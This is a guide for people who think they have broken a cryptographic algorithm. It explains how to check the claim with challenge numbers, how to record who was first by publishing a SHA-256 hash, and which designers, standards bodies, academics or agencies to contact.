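Factoring a large number can also mislead if the number is smaller than those used in practice. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit challenge number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best long-established method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work.

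A convincing test therefore needs a fresh, full-size number from someone else. The other person uses standard software to generate two random 1,024-bit primes and sends the user only their product. If the user returns both primes within the agreed time, the other person multiplies them to check the answer. Two or three numbers are enough. The user should not choose the number, because they might already know its factors, or use a real website's key, because the factors would let them impersonate the site. Posting the factors of a famous unsolved number would be convincing, but it would also alert attackers to the break before anyone had prepared.

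Other complete breaks allow similar tests.

| Claimed ability | The checker sends | The user returns |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring RSA numbers | The product of two new random primes | Both primes |
| Reading encrypted messages | A new public key and a random message encrypted with it | The message |
| Forging digital signatures | A new public key and a random message | A signature that ordinary software accepts |

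An assistant that can run programs could generate a number for a first trial, as long as it keeps the primes out of the conversation. This trial would not persuade anyone else, but most mistaken claims would fail it, so the user could avoid reporting them. The assistant should do the multiplication with a program, and should not call a method sound just because the explanation reads well. It may also decline to develop the attack further, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards against help with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

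A user cannot test an attack by running it if the attack is faster than earlier ones but still impractical. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, makes this distinction using two attacks that Anthropic had published the day before. One was a practical attack on a weaker version of HAWK, a proposed signature method, and anyone could check it by running the code. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process that same day. The other sped up an attack on a simplified version of the cipher AES. Claude had developed it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

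A machine-checked proof helps with claims like the AES one, although an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what the finder thinks it means. For a quantum algorithm, such a proof may be the only option. In each of these cases, the user has to show the method to somebody.

### Proving who was first

A user who worries that someone else will take credit for the method can publish a hash of the write-up before sharing it. A hash function such as SHA-256, which is widely used, turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to find a second file with the same hash.

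On most Linux systems, this command prints the hash of the write-up:

```
sha256sum writeup.pdf
```

The user posts the hash somewhere that records the date and doesn't let them edit the post later, such as a public mailing list with several archives. When they publish the write-up, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the posted hash. The user must keep the exact file, because even saving it again in a different program could change the hash. If the write-up is only a few lines long, they should add a line of random characters before hashing it, or someone could guess the text and check the guess against the posted hash.

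A matching hash proves that the text existed on that date, but not that the method works or that the user invented it. Someone could also publish hashes of ten theories and later reveal only the one that proved right, so a single hash under the user's own name is more convincing. The post doesn't need a title like "RSA is broken", which could start the kind of rumour that spread in November. If the user claims to have broken SHA-256 itself, they should use a different hash function. They also don't need a challenge, because two different files with the same hash are enough proof.

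### Whom to tell

| Recipient | Why | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's designers | They can often tell quickly whether an attack is real | For an old standard, they may have retired |
| The standards body | It can warn users and choose a replacement | Its discussion lists may be public |
| Academic cryptographers | They can run a challenge and check a proof | They receive many mistaken claims |
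| A national agency | It can warn banks and governments privately | It may also break codes |

Designers sometimes accept a break of their own work quickly. Jao, one of SIKE's designers, confirmed the attack on it within minutes, and HAWK's designers withdrew their method within a day. NIST sets standards for many algorithms in use, and its post-quantum forum is open to anyone. Internet protocols also rely on the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart. The group's mailing list is also public, so the user should write privately to its chairs and ask how to send something confidential.

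The best academic to approach is one who has published attacks on the same algorithm. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break and lists a contact address on its website. But as of late November, the group had not explained how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, so a user should not rely on it alone.

Contacting a national agency becomes important if the method passes a full-size test and the algorithm is widely used. The user can write to the agency and to an independent cryptographer on the same day, so that someone outside government also knows about the break. If the method has not passed a test and the user has no proof that an expert could check, the user has nothing to report yet.

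The first message to a cryptographer can be very short:

```
Subject: Could you send me a number to factor?

I think I have a fast way to factor 2,048-bit RSA numbers. I haven't told anyone how it works, and you can test it without seeing it.

Please multiply two new random 1,024-bit primes and send me only
the product. I will return both primes within 48 hours.

A friend has already tried this with three numbers, and all three
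worked. If yours does too, I would like your advice on whom to
tell next.
```

A busy expert can set this test in a few minutes. If the method is wrong, the user won't be able to answer, and the expert won't have to read a long proof to find out.
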